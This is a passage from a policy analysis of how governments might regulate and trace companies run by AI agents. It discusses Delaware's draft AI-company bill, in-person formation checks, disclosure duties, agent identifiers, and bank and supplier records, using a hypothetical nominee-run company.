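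The requirement would be stronger if the accountable person had to be able to stop the AI. Reed could then prevent harm, not merely take the blame for it. Delaware is considering a similar rule for a trial of companies with AI managers. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill, would make applicants swear that they have the technical and operational ability to terminate their AI agent. It would also make them plan how to wind up the company's business if the authorities end the trial early. However, an oath doesn't prove that applicants can stop the AI, and whoever pays Reed could pay him not to stop it.

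Knobel also wants governments to suspend remote company formation until they have a reliable way to check video. Founders would instead go to a police station, a bank or another official agency. This would stop an AI from forming companies under invented names without human help. It would also slow down mass formation, since 300 companies would need 300 visits, and staff might recognise someone who came every week.

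The main objection is that in-person visits would burden honest founders. If 500,000 founders a year each spent two hours on a visit, honest people would lose nearly a million hours. EU countries also can't end online formation entirely, because a directive requires them to offer it for at least private limited companies. And Knobel accepts that an AI could hire a nominee to attend in person.

### Declaring that an AI is in charge

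Governments could ask companies directly. In Delaware's proposed trial, an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC) would have an AI agent as its manager and a single member who must keep it adequately funded. Each AIC would have to tell the people it deals with that it is an authorised test company, that the state does not endorse it, when the test ends and how to complain (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*). It would also have to keep a log of its activities.

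Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the industry side of the project, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that a ban would fail and push AI-run business offshore, onto anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court. A legal form would give claimants a company to sue, which officials could suspend or ask a court to dissolve. This is a good argument for offering honest operators a lawful option, but it's less convincing that the form would reach dishonest ones, who could still use an ordinary LLC and not disclose the AI.

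The draft would also reveal less about owners than about AI. The applicant, which must be a Delaware entity and not an individual, becomes the AIC's only member. At a minimum, the application form must include a human contact and the criminal convictions of key staff. It need not include the applicant's beneficial owners, although the committee that decides on applications could ask for them. A customer might therefore know that an AI managed the company but be unable to find out which human owned it. Quinn adds that many records submitted to the regulators would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

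Nobody had introduced the draft in Delaware's legislature by 19 November 2026. On 26 October, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor to request documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

Voluntary labels can be unreliable. Each task on RentAHuman has a field for the type of poster, and Mehta and Deshkumar found that it was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that software had submitted. Some posters may have left a default setting unchanged. A legal duty with penalties would produce more honest answers, but only if people understood the question. An owner who approves an AI's recommendations without reading them might sincerely say that a human was in charge.

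A narrower question would be easier to answer and enforce. The UK form could include the question, "Do you vote or pass on profits according to instructions from anyone else, or from an automated system?" Reed would have to admit that he was a nominee or lie. This would largely close the legal gap at Alderton, because prosecutors would need to prove that he followed instructions, but not who sent them. The question would make a case easier to win, but it would not help prosecutors find one, because they would still need his messages or payment records.

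### Identifiers for AI agents

An identifier would be a number that an AI agent had to supply when it formed a company, opened an account or signed a contract. If the same number appeared at 300 companies, investigators could connect them even if each had a different nominee. The UK's personal codes link the roles of humans who hold several.

The marketplace study slightly supports this idea. Mehta and Deshkumar found the 99 tasks using identifiers that the website assigned to each account according to how it connected. The label that posters supplied was useless. An identifier that a bank or registrar assigns should likewise be more reliable than one a company declares, but it would still fail if the agent worked through an ordinary web page under Reed's name.

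Humans are also easier to number than software. Reed has one face, but an operator can copy an agent in seconds, change its instructions or replace the model it runs on. If every copy had its own number, the 300 companies would again look unconnected, but if all copies of a popular model shared one, thousands of businesses with nothing else in common would look connected. The most useful number would probably identify the operator, the person or company that runs the agent and pays for it, though a dishonest operator could hire a nominee for that role as well.

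### Bank and computing records

The best evidence about Alderton is likely to come from records it does not write itself. Its bank would know who opened the account, which devices sent instructions, where the profits went and whether an AI agent had connected through a service such as Meow. None of this proves who made a decision, because an owner may tell an agent to make payments the owner has chosen. But if the agent made every payment for a year and Reed never logged in, his claim to run the company would be hard to believe.

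An AI supplier's records could reveal more, because they might include the customer's payment details, the instructions that set the agent's goals and the messages it sent to Reed. In Delaware's draft, "record" covers everything an AI agent receives as input or creates as output, and applicants must let the state audit the records relevant to the trial. An investigator could read how Alderton reached a decision, which is rarely possible with a human director.

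Such records would also contain the private business of every honest customer, so giving registrars routine access would be out of proportion to a search for perhaps 1,000 companies among 5 million. It would be more reasonable to require suppliers to keep basic records for a fixed period and to let investigators obtain them case by case with a court order. Investigators would first need grounds for suspicion, which the company's entry on the register would not provide.

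Operators can also avoid both kinds of record. A cryptocurrency wallet needs no bank, although the payments may be visible on a public blockchain. An operator who runs a downloaded AI model on their own computers leaves no instructions with an outside supplier. Investigators would then depend on logs that the operator had kept and could alter, so they might do better to start with Reed's phone and the £500.
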